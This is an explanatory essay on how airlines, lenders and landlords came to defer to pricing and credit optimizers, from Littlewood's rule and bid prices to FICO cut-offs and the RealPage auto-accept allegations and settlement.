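# How firms came to defer to opaque optimizers in revenue management and credit

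## How pricing and lending decisions moved from staff to systems

Revenue management uses demand forecasts to decide how many units of a perishable stock, such as airline seats, hotel rooms or apartments, to sell at each price. Airlines developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and hotels, car rental firms, retailers and landlords later adopted versions of it. Credit scoring uses recorded facts about borrowers to estimate how likely each is to default. It began in American consumer lending in the 1950s and reached mortgages in the 1990s.

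In both revenue management and credit, firms moved decisions that employees had made by judgment to an optimizer, software that picks the action that scores best on a stated target. For an airline, the target is the revenue it expects from a flight or from its whole network. A credit score alone is a prediction, and it becomes part of an optimizer when a lender combines it with a cut-off, the score below which the lender refuses an application or sends it for review.

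Staff usually kept the right to overrule pricing and lending systems. A firm defers to a system when its staff can formally overrule it but the system effectively decides the outcome. Such deference took hold decades before modern machine learning, often in firms where nobody could fully explain why the software had produced a particular price or refusal. This history may therefore help predict how firms will treat advanced AI.

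### Littlewood's rule

An airline seat loses all its value when the plane leaves the gate. Until 1972, almost all mathematical work on reservations dealt with overbooking, which means selling more tickets than there are seats because some passengers will not turn up. Discount fares then created a different problem. *Revenue Management*, a 1999 survey of the field by McGill and van Ryzin, traces it to the early 1970s, when BOAC, the British state airline that became British Airways, began offering "earlybird" fares to people who booked at least 21 days ahead. Because discount customers booked first, BOAC had to decide how many seats to hold for later full-fare passengers. It would turn some of them away if it held too few seats and fly with empty seats if it held too many. Holding a fixed percentage did not work, because booking patterns varied with the season, the day of the week, the itinerary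 and the gap between the fares.

Ken Littlewood worked in BOAC's operations research team, a group that applied mathematics to the running of the airline. His answer came in a 1972 conference paper that a journal later reprinted as *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (2005). He proposed that the airline maximize the revenue from a flight instead of the number of people on it. A discount booking brings in a known sum now. Refusing it keeps a seat free, and that seat is worth the high fare multiplied by the chance that a high-fare passenger eventually buys it. The airline should therefore go on holding seats for the high fare as long as

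chance of selling the seat at the high fare > low fare ÷ high fare.

The number of seats that pass this test is the protection level.

Suppose the two fares are $400 and $160. Since $160 is 40% of $400, the airline holds a seat while the chance of selling it at $400 is above 40%. Suppose also that demand at the high fare averages 50 passengers and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The 30th held seat then has about an 84% chance of selling at $400, so it is worth about $337 on average. The 50th has a 50% chance and is worth $200. The 55th has a chance of just over 40% and is worth slightly more than $160, while the 56th is worth about $153. The airline therefore holds 55 seats and offers the rest at the discount.

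The protection level is 55 seats, above the forecast of 50, because the two possible mistakes cost different amounts. Holding one seat too many loses a $160 sale, while holding one too few loses the $240 difference between the fares. If the discount fare rises to $240, holding too many becomes the more expensive mistake, and the protection level falls to about 45, below average demand. An analyst who simply held back the forecast number of seats would be wrong in both cases. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the vendor who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

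### American Airlines after deregulation

American Airlines had the data to apply such a rule before it had much freedom to set fares. It had worked with IBM to build SABRE, a central reservations computer that was fully operational in 1964, and by the mid-1970s travel agents had terminals in their offices. The system recorded how each flight filled, fare by fare. But the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled US fares. The board began relaxing its rules in 1977, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 made the change official. This chronology comes from *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, which the historian Guillaume Yon wrote for INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

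Low-cost airlines entered the market immediately. According to *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005), the best known, People Express, started in 1981 with fares 50% to 70% below the major carriers'. American Airlines could not cut all its fares to that level and survive. Robert Crandall, then a senior executive there and later its chief, saw that most of its flights left with empty seats and that carrying one more passenger cost almost nothing. American could sell those seats as cheaply as any newcomer, provided its business customers did not buy them too. Its Super Saver fares, launched in April 1977, therefore required purchase 30 days ahead and a minimum stay, terms that few business travelers could meet.

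The restrictions kept most business travelers out of the cheap fares, but American still had to decide how many cheap seats to offer. It first set aside a fixed share of each flight, then found that flights differed too much for that. According to Yon's *Marketplace Engineers at Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with the engineers, American then hired hundreds of analysts, gave each a set of flights, and asked them to divide the seats among the fares from about a year before departure. By the mid-1980s there were at least three fares in coach alone. The analysts struggled, and around 1982 or 1983 management told the operations research department to automate the work.

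The resulting system was DINAMO, though accounts differ on when it was completed. The INFORMS history dates a two-fare version, based on Littlewood's work, to 1982 and the complete system to 1988. Van Ryzin and Talluri say American had DINAMO fully in place by January 1985, when the airline launched a deeper discount, the Ultimate Super Saver.

The three-year difference between the dates matters because the most famous story in the field depends on it. People Express made a profit of $60 million in 1984 and a loss of more than $160 million in 1986, the year its owners sold it to Continental. Its chief executive, Donald Burr, later said that "what changed was American's ability to do widespread Yield Management", using the older name for revenue management. If the later date is right, People Express failed before the full system existed, and American did the damage with a partial version and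 very aggressive fares. Burr's account may also be self-serving, since he was explaining his own company's failure. Still, the mechanism he describes is believable. American could match a rival's advertised fare across an entire market because its software limited how many seats it sold at that fare on each departure. Other airlines certainly learned from the episode, however much of the failure was due to software.

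### More fares, connecting flights and bid prices

Littlewood's rule covers two fares on one flight. Peter Belobaba extended it to many fares in a 1987 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His method, Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, applies the same comparison repeatedly, working down from the top fare. An example from his teaching, in Belobaba (2006), in *Introduction to Revenue Management*, shows the steps:

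- The top fare is $1,000, with demand averaging 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The next fare is $700. The airline holds seats for the top fare while the chance of selling them exceeds 70%, which gives 8 seats.
- To protect both of these fares against a $500 fare, the method lumps them together. Their average fare, weighted by demand, is $820, and their combined demand averages 25. The airline holds seats while the chance of selling them exceeds 500 ÷ 820, or 61%, which gives 23 seats.
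- On an aircraft with 80 seats, the airline will therefore sell at most 72 seats at $700 or less, and at most 57 at $500 or less. A customer paying $1,000 can have any seat that is left.

Combining two fares into one average is a shortcut that does not guarantee the best possible answer, but it was quick to compute and worked with the reservation systems airlines already owned. By the late 1980s, airlines could open and close up to 26 fare classes on a flight, for bookings up to a year ahead. The reservation technology set that limit, which was still in place three decades later, when Belobaba, Brunger and Wittman (2017) described the industry's first steps beyond it in *Advances in Airline Pricing, Revenue Management, and Distribution*.

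Connecting passengers made it harder to decide which bookings to accept. After deregulation the big US airlines routed traffic through hubs, so a seat from Los Angeles to Dallas might go to someone stopping in Dallas or to someone continuing to Miami. A discount passenger to Miami can be worth more than a full-fare passenger to Dallas, especially if the flight from Dallas to Miami has room. An analyst who manages only the Los Angeles to Dallas flight cannot see this. American first addressed the problem by sorting the fares on each flight, local and connecting, into a limited number of groups of similar value and setting a protection level for each group.

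A neater solution, the bid price, came out of MIT around 1990. A bid price is the system's estimate of what one more seat or room is worth, and the firm refuses offers below it. In the standard method, a computer uses the average forecast demand for every itinerary and fare, and the capacity of every flight, to find the mix of bookings that brings in the most revenue. The same calculation gives each flight's bid price, which is the amount total revenue would rise if that flight had one more seat. The fare for a trip on several flights has to exceed the sum of their bid prices.

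Belobaba's 2008 lecture slides, *Airline Revenue Management*, describe a route from A to D through B and C, with bid prices of $34, $201 and $169 for the three flights. The airline accepts a passenger who pays $223 to fly only from B to C, since that is more than $201. It refuses one who offers $379 for the whole trip, since the three seats together are worth $404. Refusing the higher fare could easily look like a mistake to the customer or to a sales agent on the telephone.

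Hotels took up bid prices before most airlines did, because length of stay gives them the same problem. Marriott's consultants noticed during Oktoberfest in Munich that a hotel selling every room at the top rate for the peak nights would turn away guests who wanted a lower rate but would also have filled the quiet nights on either side. Holiday Inn adopted bid prices in 1992 and Club Med in 1993. American Airlines switched to them in 1998.

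That same year, Talluri and van Ryzin (1998) proved in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management* that the method can give wrong answers. Their example has two connecting flights with one seat left on each, and two periods in which to sell them. In the first period, a customer arrives who wants either one of the flights for $250 (a 30% chance for each) or both for $500 (40%). In the second, there is an 80% chance that a customer arrives who wants both for $500. The best policy is to refuse the single-flight customers and accept the one who wants both, which earns $440 on average. No pair of bid prices can produce this policy, because each price would have to be above $250 to keep out the single-flight customers, yet the two could add up to no more than $500. The best any bid prices can do is $400. Talluri and van Ryzin also proved that the shortfall becomes negligible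 relative to revenue when flights are large and sales are many, provided the airline uses the right bid prices. This result is reassuring for a major airline, but the industry was already adopting bid prices before anyone had established it.

### Scorecards and cut-offs

Lending went through a similar change with simpler arithmetic. A scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant, and the score is the sum of the points. Typical facts are time in the current job and time at the current address (Scientific Marketer, 2007).

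To make a scorecard, a statistician takes a sample of past borrowers with known outcomes and labels each one good or bad by a fixed definition, such as whether the borrower missed three payments in a row within a year. The statistician then chooses points so that the totals separate the good accounts from the bad as well as possible. The lender looks up how past borrowers at each total performed. If 50 of every 1,000 borrowers with a certain score defaulted, the lender estimates that a new applicant with that score has a 5% chance of defaulting. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that new applicants resemble past borrowers.

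The cut-off follows from what each outcome is worth. Suppose a loan that the borrower repays earns the lender $300 and a default costs $4,000. With p as the probability of default, the lender expects to make money when

(1 − p) × $300 > p × $4,000,

which means when p is below 300 ÷ 4,300, or about 7%. Put another way, the lender needs more than 13.3 good loans to pay for each bad one. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 good borrowers for each bad one at a score of 200, and the ratio doubles with every 20 additional points. The ratio passes 13.3 between 208 and 209, so the lender should accept applicants from 209 upward.

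Lenders were often less exact than this. Many chose a cut-off by the share of applicants it would accept, or by the ratio of good to bad accounts just above it. These lenders needed the scorecard only to rank applicants correctly, and did not use the estimated probability in the decision.

Most people excluded by a cut-off would have repaid. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, illustrated this with deliberately extreme numbers in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003). Of 100,000 applicants, 30,000 score below 620, and 10% of those will default. A cut-off at 620 therefore excludes 3,000 defaulters and 27,000 people who would have repaid. At the $300 profit per repaid loan and $4,000 loss per default used above, the lender is still right to refuse them all, since lending to the whole group would earn $8.1 million and lose $12 million. Bradford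 objected that the refusals fell disproportionately on minority applicants. In his example, all 10,000 minority applicants score below 620, so the lender turns away 9,000 who would have repaid, or 90% of minority applicants, compared with 20% of white applicants. He did not allege that scoring systems were intentionally discriminatory. The score ranks people by risk, but the ranking does not determine whether a given amount of extra profit justifies a given number of refusals.

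### From custom scorecards to a general score

Before credit scoring, a credit manager at a bank or department store decided who got credit. Part of the job was to judge whether a person seemed organized and mature, as the historian Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022). A manager could turn people down for suspected drinking, or for their race, sex or marital status.

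Some lenders replaced this with point scoring well before they had suitable computers. Spiegel's, a mail-order company in Chicago, reportedly had a manual scoring system in the 1950s, designed by Henry Wells. Teams of women ran it with boxes of punch cards and 42-pound calculators, according to Poon (2017). William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac and Company, now FICO, in 1956. In Poon's account, the company sold its own version so persistently that, at least in the United States, many local systems like Spiegel's did not develop side by side. It built a separate scorecard for each client because a bank's customers differed statistically from a department store's, so a model for one would not fit the other.

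Credit bureaus, the companies that collect borrowers' payment records, began moving their files onto computers in the 1960s and 1970s. Because memory was scarce, they kept what was easy to count, such as the number of credit cards a person held, and dropped impressions of character. This removed a good deal of prejudice from the files, along with soft information (knowledge about a borrower that the data do not record), some of which was presumably useful.

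Standard bureau files made a standard score possible. In 1989 Fair, Isaac released a general score that any lender could buy without commissioning its own model. Mortgage lenders were slow to show interest. Sally Taylor, then a product manager at the company, recalled going to a lot of lunches with mortgage brokers to explain what a score was.

The change came in 1995 through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-chartered companies that buy home loans from lenders, giving them money to lend again. In July, Freddie Mac asked lenders to add credit bureau scores to their usual review of credit histories and to examine low scorers most rigorously. The same year it introduced Loan Prospector, automated underwriting software that takes a loan application and returns a recommendation. When Freddie Mac executive Ann Schnare described these events in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details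 Evolution of Credit Scoring*, the company expected Loan Prospector to handle half of the loans it bought by the end of that year. Fannie Mae followed Freddie Mac with an eight-page letter to its lenders that mentioned a score of 620 and said that loans with particularly low scores, a small fraction of the total, accounted for about half of all defaults.

Reports from the time show that one company requested FICO scores on mortgage applications and the other strongly encouraged them, though Marketplace describes these events as a decision to require a score on every application. The effect was much the same. Rob Kaufman writes on FICO's own consumer site that 90% of top lenders use its scores.

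### Short formulas and opacity

The mathematics behind these methods was simple by present standards. Anyone with a table of the normal distribution can check a protection level on paper, and clerks added up scorecards by hand. In later lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Belobaba calls the airline problem "relatively simple" in retrospect. The traditional models assumed that demand for each fare was separate, that passengers would buy only the fare they preferred, and that past bookings predicted future ones.

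Yet decisions could already be opaque, meaning that the people responsible for them could not say why the system had produced them. A bid price for the flight from Los Angeles to Dallas depends on forecasts for every itinerary that uses the flight, and on how full all the connecting flights are. If demand for Miami rises, a discount fare to Dallas may disappear, and the analyst in charge of the Dallas flight will not find the reason in that flight's bookings. A loan officer could add up the points on a scorecard without knowing why five years at one address was worth more than two, because an outside supplier had derived the points statistically from a sample of old accounts. Each step could be inspected, but there were many steps, spread across people, departments and companies. Machine learning later made the individual steps hard to understand as well.

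### Why firms handed the decisions over

The most obvious reason is volume. Belobaba calculates that a large US airline with 2,000 flights a day, 10 fare classes and 300 days of advance booking has 6 million booking limits in force at any moment. McGill and van Ryzin cite a figure of 5,000 transactions a second at peak times for a large reservation system, which leaves milliseconds for each. In that time, the software only looks up whether the fare class is open or closed, according to limits it computed earlier. An analyst can intervene only beforehand, by adjusting a forecast or a limit. Lenders faced a milder version of this problem as demand for credit grew after the Second World War. In Lauer's words, "it just took too long" to have a person vet every application.

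Firms automated because of the volume of decisions, but they chose optimizers over crude rules, such as discounting 30% of seats on every flight, because of evidence that optimizers made more money. Belobaba (1987), in *Air travel demand and airline seat inventory management*, surveyed airlines and found that they controlled seats by ad hoc methods that relied heavily on human judgment. He then tested his method on a sample of real flights at Western Airlines. The flights under automatic control carried more passengers at a lower average fare than those that staff managed by the existing methods, and they brought in more revenue. This pattern suggests that staff had been holding too many seats for high-paying passengers who never came. The test was not independent, since Belobaba had developed the method himself.

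Airlines can easily mistake a high average fare for success. In one of Belobaba's teaching examples, an airline with a 200-seat aircraft carries 110 passengers and takes in $28,940 when it aims for a high average fare. It carries 160 passengers and takes in $30,160 when it aims to fill the plane. When it aims to maximize revenue, it carries 136 passengers and takes in $31,250.

Estimates of the total gain are fairly consistent. Belobaba puts it at 4% to 6% of revenue for flight-by-flight control with overbooking, and a further 1% to 2% for control across the network. American's own estimate, reported in *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992), was $1.4 billion over three years, with more than $500 million a year expected after that. These numbers come from people who built or sold the systems, and they depend on what the airline would have earned otherwise,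 which nobody observes. Part of an early adopter's gain may also have come from taking rivals' passengers, which could not last once the rivals had their own systems. But even if the estimates are much too high, the gains were large. Van Ryzin and Talluri estimate that 4% to 5% of revenue was about what many airlines earned as total profit in a good year.

Lenders had their own evidence, since they could check a score's prediction against later repayments. Freddie Mac adopted scoring after several years of research on how mortgages had performed. Lenders and loan buyers also often spoke of consistency, meaning that two applicants with the same record would get the same answer. FICO's Taylor told Marketplace that scoring let lenders decide consistently and monitor how much better their decisions had become. Consistency is useful to managers even when accuracy does not improve. An executive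 who wants to take less risk can raise a cut-off by ten points and know that every branch will follow, which is hard to achieve by asking several hundred loan officers to be more careful.

Credit scoring also helped banks in court, because their lawyers could defend a validated scorecard more easily than a manager's impression. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, prohibited lenders from refusing credit on grounds such as sex, marital status, race or religion. The regulations under the Act allowed statistically reliable scoring systems and treated scoring as objective, in contrast to "judgmental" lending. Bradford thought this confidence in the fairness of scores was unwarranted.

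Overriding a credit score could itself become a legal risk. In his statement for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Paul Smith, a lawyer at the American Bankers Association, cited a 1999 settlement between the Department of Justice and Deposit Guaranty Bank. The bank had credit scores but let its loan officers override them freely, and Smith said the violations came from the overrides, not the scoring model. The bank that took over Deposit Guaranty limited its officers' authority to override scores and reviewed the overrides they made. Smith spoke for an industry that liked scoring, so his reading of the case is favorable to scoring, but a cautious compliance department would probably act on the same reading.

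Mortgage lenders had less choice than airlines did. A lender that sells its loans has to meet the buyer's standards, and the buyer can demand that it take back any loan that falls short. In its letter, Fannie Mae promised not to second-guess past loans by the new method, but only for a transitional period, and Freddie Mac was already using scores to check the quality of the loans it bought. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* concluded that lenders did not have "any genuine alternatives". A small bank might have believed, perhaps correctly, that its own officers' judgment of local borrowers was more reliable than any score. It would still have had to collect the scores and worry about every loan it made despite a poor one.

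Airlines adopted revenue management under pressure from competitors. Van Ryzin and Talluri write that after People Express, carriers without it "scrambled to get" it. By 1999 most of the world's major airlines had some form of it. In 2008 Belobaba was still telling students that network control was essential to avoid losing revenue to competitors. An airline in that position has reason to use the software if it believes a rival with a similar system will take the profitable passengers and leave it the rest, even if it isn't convinced the software is right or doesn't understand it well.

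But competition pushed some firms to change faster than others. In 2006, when most of the 25 largest airlines had modern systems, many smaller carriers were still trying to use basic ones effectively. Belobaba blamed a poor understanding of revenue management principles across the company, a habit of judging flights by how full they were or by the average fare, and sales and marketing departments powerful enough to get their way on how seats were allocated. Some of these airlines had the software but kept making decisions much as they had before.

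## When a recommendation becomes the decision

The airlines that owned revenue management software but kept allocating seats much as before were still making their own decisions. Staff at other firms had the same right to overrule the software but almost never did. Contracts and job descriptions may be identical in both kinds of firm, so they don't show who is in control.

### Formal and real authority

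In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe this difference as one between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the outcome.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate must choose one of several projects. Neither knows at first what each project would pay, but both can put effort into finding out. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If the manager learns the payoffs, the manager picks the project that suits the manager best. Otherwise, the subordinate proposes the project that suits the subordinate best, and the manager approves it if such proposals are better on average than doing nothing. The subordinate has then made the decision, although the manager could have refused.

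Write E for the probability that the manager learns the payoffs and e for the probability that the subordinate does. Write B for the value to the manager of the manager's best project, and α for the fraction of B that the manager gets, on average, from the subordinate's favorite. Before counting the cost of effort, the manager can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The first term covers the decisions the manager really makes, and the second covers those the subordinate makes, which happen with probability (1 − E) × e.

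Pricing software can take the subordinate's place in this model. It always has a recommendation, so e is 1, and a manager who looks into one price in ten leaves the other nine to the software. Deferring this way may be sensible. Suppose a rent that the manager has researched earns $100 a month more than leaving the old rent alone, and the software's rent earns $90 more on average. Research then gains $10, so if it takes $15 worth of the manager's time, the manager should accept the software's rent without looking. If the software's average fell to $70, research would gain $30 and be worth doing. But the manager can learn the average only by researching some rents, and a manager who has stopped may not notice that it has fallen.

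In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way, which gives the manager a reason to check less. That reason does not apply to software, which needs no motivation. Two other conditions that strengthen subordinates in the model do carry over, and airlines had plenty of both: managers with too many decisions to examine, and decisions that cannot wait. The company that sells the software also has its own interests, even though the software has none.

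In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a firm that defers to a system keeps formal authority over a decision while the system holds real authority. Under automation, nobody has the right to decide the individual case. A reservation computer that rejects a booking in milliseconds is automated, even if an analyst could have adjusted the limits the day before. Deference also differs from weighing advice. If the software recommends a rent of $2,100 and a property manager settles on $2,050 because a new building is about to open across the street, the manager has used the software without deferring to it.

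Independent agreement is harder to rule out. If the manager would have charged $2,100 anyway, the firm's records will contain a recommendation and a matching rent, just as they would if the manager had deferred. The two cases differ in what the manager would have done with another recommendation. Suppose a fault in the software had raised it to $2,200 while nothing else changed. A manager who agreed independently would still charge $2,100, one who weighs advice might charge $2,120, and one who defers would charge $2,200. Firms rarely have records of such a comparison, because the recommendation usually changes when the market does, and the manager can see the market too.

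### Degrees of delegation

What happens when no employee acts is a good guide to how much of a decision a firm has delegated to software. The firm delegates least when the software displays a price but the old one stands until an employee enters a new one. It delegates more if staff must respond to every recommendation and find it easier to accept than to refuse. It delegates still more if the software's price takes effect unless someone stops it, perhaps only for small changes at first and later for large ones. At the extreme, the firm moves from deference to automation, and staff cannot override individual prices. They control only the settings and whether the firm keeps using the software.

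A firm can go most of this way without changing anyone's job description. Widening a limit in a settings menu is enough.

### A morning with RealPage's software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends apartment rents. The fullest public description of how landlords used it comes from an antitrust suit that the US Justice Department and a group of states filed in August 2024 and extended to six large landlords in January 2025. The amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) quotes internal documents and testimony, but it gives only the plaintiffs' side. RealPage settled without admitting any of the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. The central charge is that competing landlords illegally shared data and aligned their rents through the software. The allegations about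 how landlords used the software day to day are relevant to deference whether or not that charge is right.

According to the complaint, landlords used two RealPage products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, at properties with about 3 million apartments. Each night the software forecasts vacancies and lease applications at a property. If leasing is faster or slower than forecast, or rents at competing properties have changed, it recommends a new rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments, such as the one-bedrooms).

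The department alleges that RealPage asked property managers to review these recommendations by 9:30 every morning. A manager could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. Managers could accept the recommendations for every floor plan in one action, but they had to reject them one at a time and justify each rejection with "specific business commentary." Keeping the previous day's rent counted as a rejection, so it also required an explanation.

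RealPage also limited the reasons it accepted for rejecting a recommended price. The manager had to point to something the model could not take into account, such as building work nearby. Preferring another price was not enough. A manager who thought the software had analyzed the demand data incorrectly therefore had no obvious grounds for refusing. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since the software has far more data than a manager, whose advantage lies in knowing what the data leave out.

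A pricing advisor employed by RealPage then reviewed the refusals. Within an hour of the property manager's review, the advisor accepted the prices they agreed on and took any dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who was typically the property manager's boss. If a property manager wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising, the advisor would "stop the process" and contact the manager's superiors. Some landlords used their own revenue managers instead, but RealPage required them to take a multiday course and pass a written exam. One client complained to RealPage that it was almost as if the company had "made it hard to do anything but" accept the recommendations.

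A manager who disagreed with three recommendations out of eight could therefore accept all eight at once, or write three justifications and perhaps have to defend them to a superior. Unlike the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, who always acts on good information, a property manager in this position might know that a rent was wrong and let it stand.

But property managers work for landlords, and landlords chose this arrangement. One client agreed with RealPage that the checks were useful for stopping property managers from acting on emotion. Landlords who bought the advisory service also agreed to change their leasing agents' commissions to favor revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. A head office may have wanted all this to control its own staff, much as bank executives used cut-offs to get the same answer from every branch. In that case the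 property manager lost real authority, but the head office may have gained some of it. The head office still controlled pricing in a broad sense if it examined the rents and changed the settings when the rents looked wrong, but if it only checked that its managers were complying, the software controlled pricing.

Some landlords did form their own views. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, one participant said that the software had been too slow to respond at about a third of the communities they managed, and that staff there were setting rents above its recommendations.

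### Acceptance by default

In the routine above, a person still has to accept each morning's prices. RealPage's software also had an auto-accept function, which applied recommended changes without anyone's approval if they stayed within set limits, by default 3% a day and 8% a week. A landlord could change the limits or switch the function off, but in its internal guidance for setting up new clients, RealPage told staff to confirm auto-accept as "on".

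On an apartment that rents for $2,000, the default limits allow changes of up to $60 in a day and $160 in a week. They limit how fast the rent can change but not the total change. Four weeks in a row of increases at the weekly limit would raise the rent to about $2,720 without anyone having to approve any of them. The department does not allege that this happened anywhere, and a manager would probably notice long before then that the apartments were not leasing.

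The software could also accept part of a change. If a landlord had switched on partial acceptance and the daily limit was 4%, a recommended increase of 5% would become an increase of 4% before anyone had reviewed it. Without partial acceptance, a recommendation beyond the limit would presumably wait for a person, and unusual recommendations most deserve review.

The complaint describes a plan to widen the limits over time. According to training material for AI Revenue Management, RealPage wanted to build enough trust for clients to let auto-accept run with very wide limits, "AKA—accept all recommendations". The company trained its advisors to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted. If a landlord did not want auto-accept, the advisor was to suggest switching it on with limits of 0%, so that it would never accept a change. The department alleges that this was meant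 to shift later discussions from whether the landlord should use auto-accept to how wide the limits should be.

A landlord that watched the software for a year at a 3% limit and found its recommendations sound would have good reason to widen the limit to 5%. But this reasoning holds only if the landlord compared the recommendations with something. A landlord that accepted nearly all of them would know how its rents and occupancy turned out but would have little idea how they would have turned out otherwise.

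### Counting acceptances

How often landlords accepted RealPage's recommendations depends heavily on how acceptance is defined. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted when the final rent for a floor plan was within 1% of the recommended rent. By that definition, the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 was 40% to 50%, according to the complaint. The department also reports the share of rents that fell within wider margins.

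Renters who brought a private suit against RealPage and landlords in October 2022 alleged a much higher rate. Their suit cited a RealPage employee as saying that landlords adopted 80% to 90% of prices without any deviation, The Real Deal (2022) reported. The same month, RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) described a similar range as "common and expected".

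| Who gives the figure | What counts as following the software | Share |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Justice | Final rent within 1% of the recommendation | 40–50% |
| U.S. Department of Justice | Final rent within 2.5% | nearly 60% |
| U.S. Department of Justice | Final rent within 5% | over 85% |
| Private plaintiffs, in The Real Deal | Landlord adopts the price without deviation | 80–90% |
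| RealPage, in 2022 | Landlord "follows" the recommendation (no definition) | about 80–95% |

On a recommended rent of $2,000, margins of 1%, 2.5% and 5% are $20, $50 and $100 either way. The 5% margin is generous, because a landlord would care about losing $100 a month. The 1% margin can be too strict. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,100 and the manager settles on $2,070. The manager has adopted 70% of the increase, but the rent is 1.4% below the recommendation, so it counts as a refusal under the 1% margin.

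The 1% margin can also be too loose. If the software recommends $2,015 and the manager refuses and keeps the rent at $2,000, RealPage's definition counts an acceptance because the two prices are less than 1% apart. A post on Multifamily Insiders, an industry site, made a related objection to the high acceptance rates reported in the press. It argued that most recommendations are small and uncontroversial, so high acceptance is to be expected and does not show that landlords feel obliged to comply.

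A RealPage employee cited in the complaint thought the gap between recommended and final rents was a better measure than a count of acceptances. The share of each recommended change that the landlord adopted would be better still. That share was 70% in the example above and zero for the manager who stayed at $2,000. Even this measure would not separate deference from independent agreement. The software also uses the property's own recent leases to calculate its recommendations, so final rents may stay close to the recommendations partly because the recommendations follow the rents.

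So the figure of over 85% is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, and the figure of 40% to 50% is weaker evidence of independence. The allegations about the daily routine are probably more informative, because they describe what a manager had to do to get a different price.

### RealPage's reply and the settlement

Two months before the department sued, RealPage (2024) published a reply to the accusations against it. The company said that its customers set their own rents, had "100% discretion" to accept or reject recommendations, and were never punished for declining. It also said that acceptance rates varied widely and were "far lower than has been falsely alleged".

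The strict measure supports the last of these statements, but the company's own 2022 document does not fit that statement well. In it, RealPage expected customers to follow 80% to 95% of recommendations, a range at least as high as the private plaintiffs' figure. RealPage may have been using "follow" more loosely, or describing an ideal customer instead of an average one. A better argument for the company is that RealPage told customers in the same document that agreeing with the software 100% of the time might mean they were using it badly. It gave examples of facts the software would miss, such as road construction or a natural disaster, and noted that many apartment operators chose to cap their rents after Hurricane Harvey displaced many households in Houston in 2017.

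The private plaintiffs described the same right of refusal very differently. In Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), they alleged that landlords had to go through an "onerous" process to reject a price, and that RealPage told landlords to accept at least 80% of the time for the software to work best. Both sides accept that landlords could refuse, and mostly disagree about how much real authority that gave them.

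RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025. Several of its terms deal directly with how recommendations become rents:

- RealPage may offer auto-accept only if each user sets the limits individually, which rules out the preset 3% and 8%.
- It may not offer software that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject a recommendation, though landlords may still keep records of their reasons in the software.
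- It may not require or reward acceptance, or give its own employees incentives to obtain it.
- Users must be able to let recommendations go below the market range by as much as they can go above it. The department had alleged that the bottom of the range was a hard floor and the top was not.

These terms mainly protect the landlord's formal authority. A landlord must now choose its own limits, but it may choose very wide ones and never look at the results. Its head office may presumably still require property managers to explain every refusal, as long as RealPage doesn't impose the requirement. The ban on impeding refusals does more, because it makes disagreeing somewhat easier, but it is doubtful that the ban changed much in practice. According to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025), RealPage paid no penalty and committed to changes it had already made. The law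 firm Morris, Manning & Martin (2025) told landlords that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

The U.S. Department of Justice received eight public comments on its settlement with RealPage and stood by the terms (*United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The terms last seven years, or four if the department decides they are no longer necessary. For the first three years, a monitor with access to RealPage's code checks compliance.

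Landlords settled separately. The judge approved an agreement with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026) and had entered a final judgment as to LivCor by the start of July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed that month, would bar the landlord from using another company's pricing software if the software requires or pays it to accept recommendations.

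In the renters' own case, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). According to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group), the settling defendants deny all wrongdoing and the court had not decided who was right. The account of the morning routine therefore remains an allegation after four years of litigation.

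### A landlord who refuses every recommendation

The department alleges that RealPage's software would shape what tenants pay even if their landlord always set rents more than 1% away from the recommended ones. By RealPage's definition, that landlord's acceptance rate would be zero, which would suggest that it does not defer to the software at all.

The software recommends a rent for each floor plan, but a renter leases a particular apartment from a particular date for a particular number of months. Once the manager enters a rent for the floor plan, recommended or not, the software calculates the individual prices from it, adjusting for features such as a view, how long the apartment has been empty and when the lease would end. If too many leases at the property ended in the same month, the landlord would have to fill many apartments at once and might have to cut rents. The software therefore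 raises the price of leases that would end in a month when many others do, but does not lower it for leases that would end in a month when few do.

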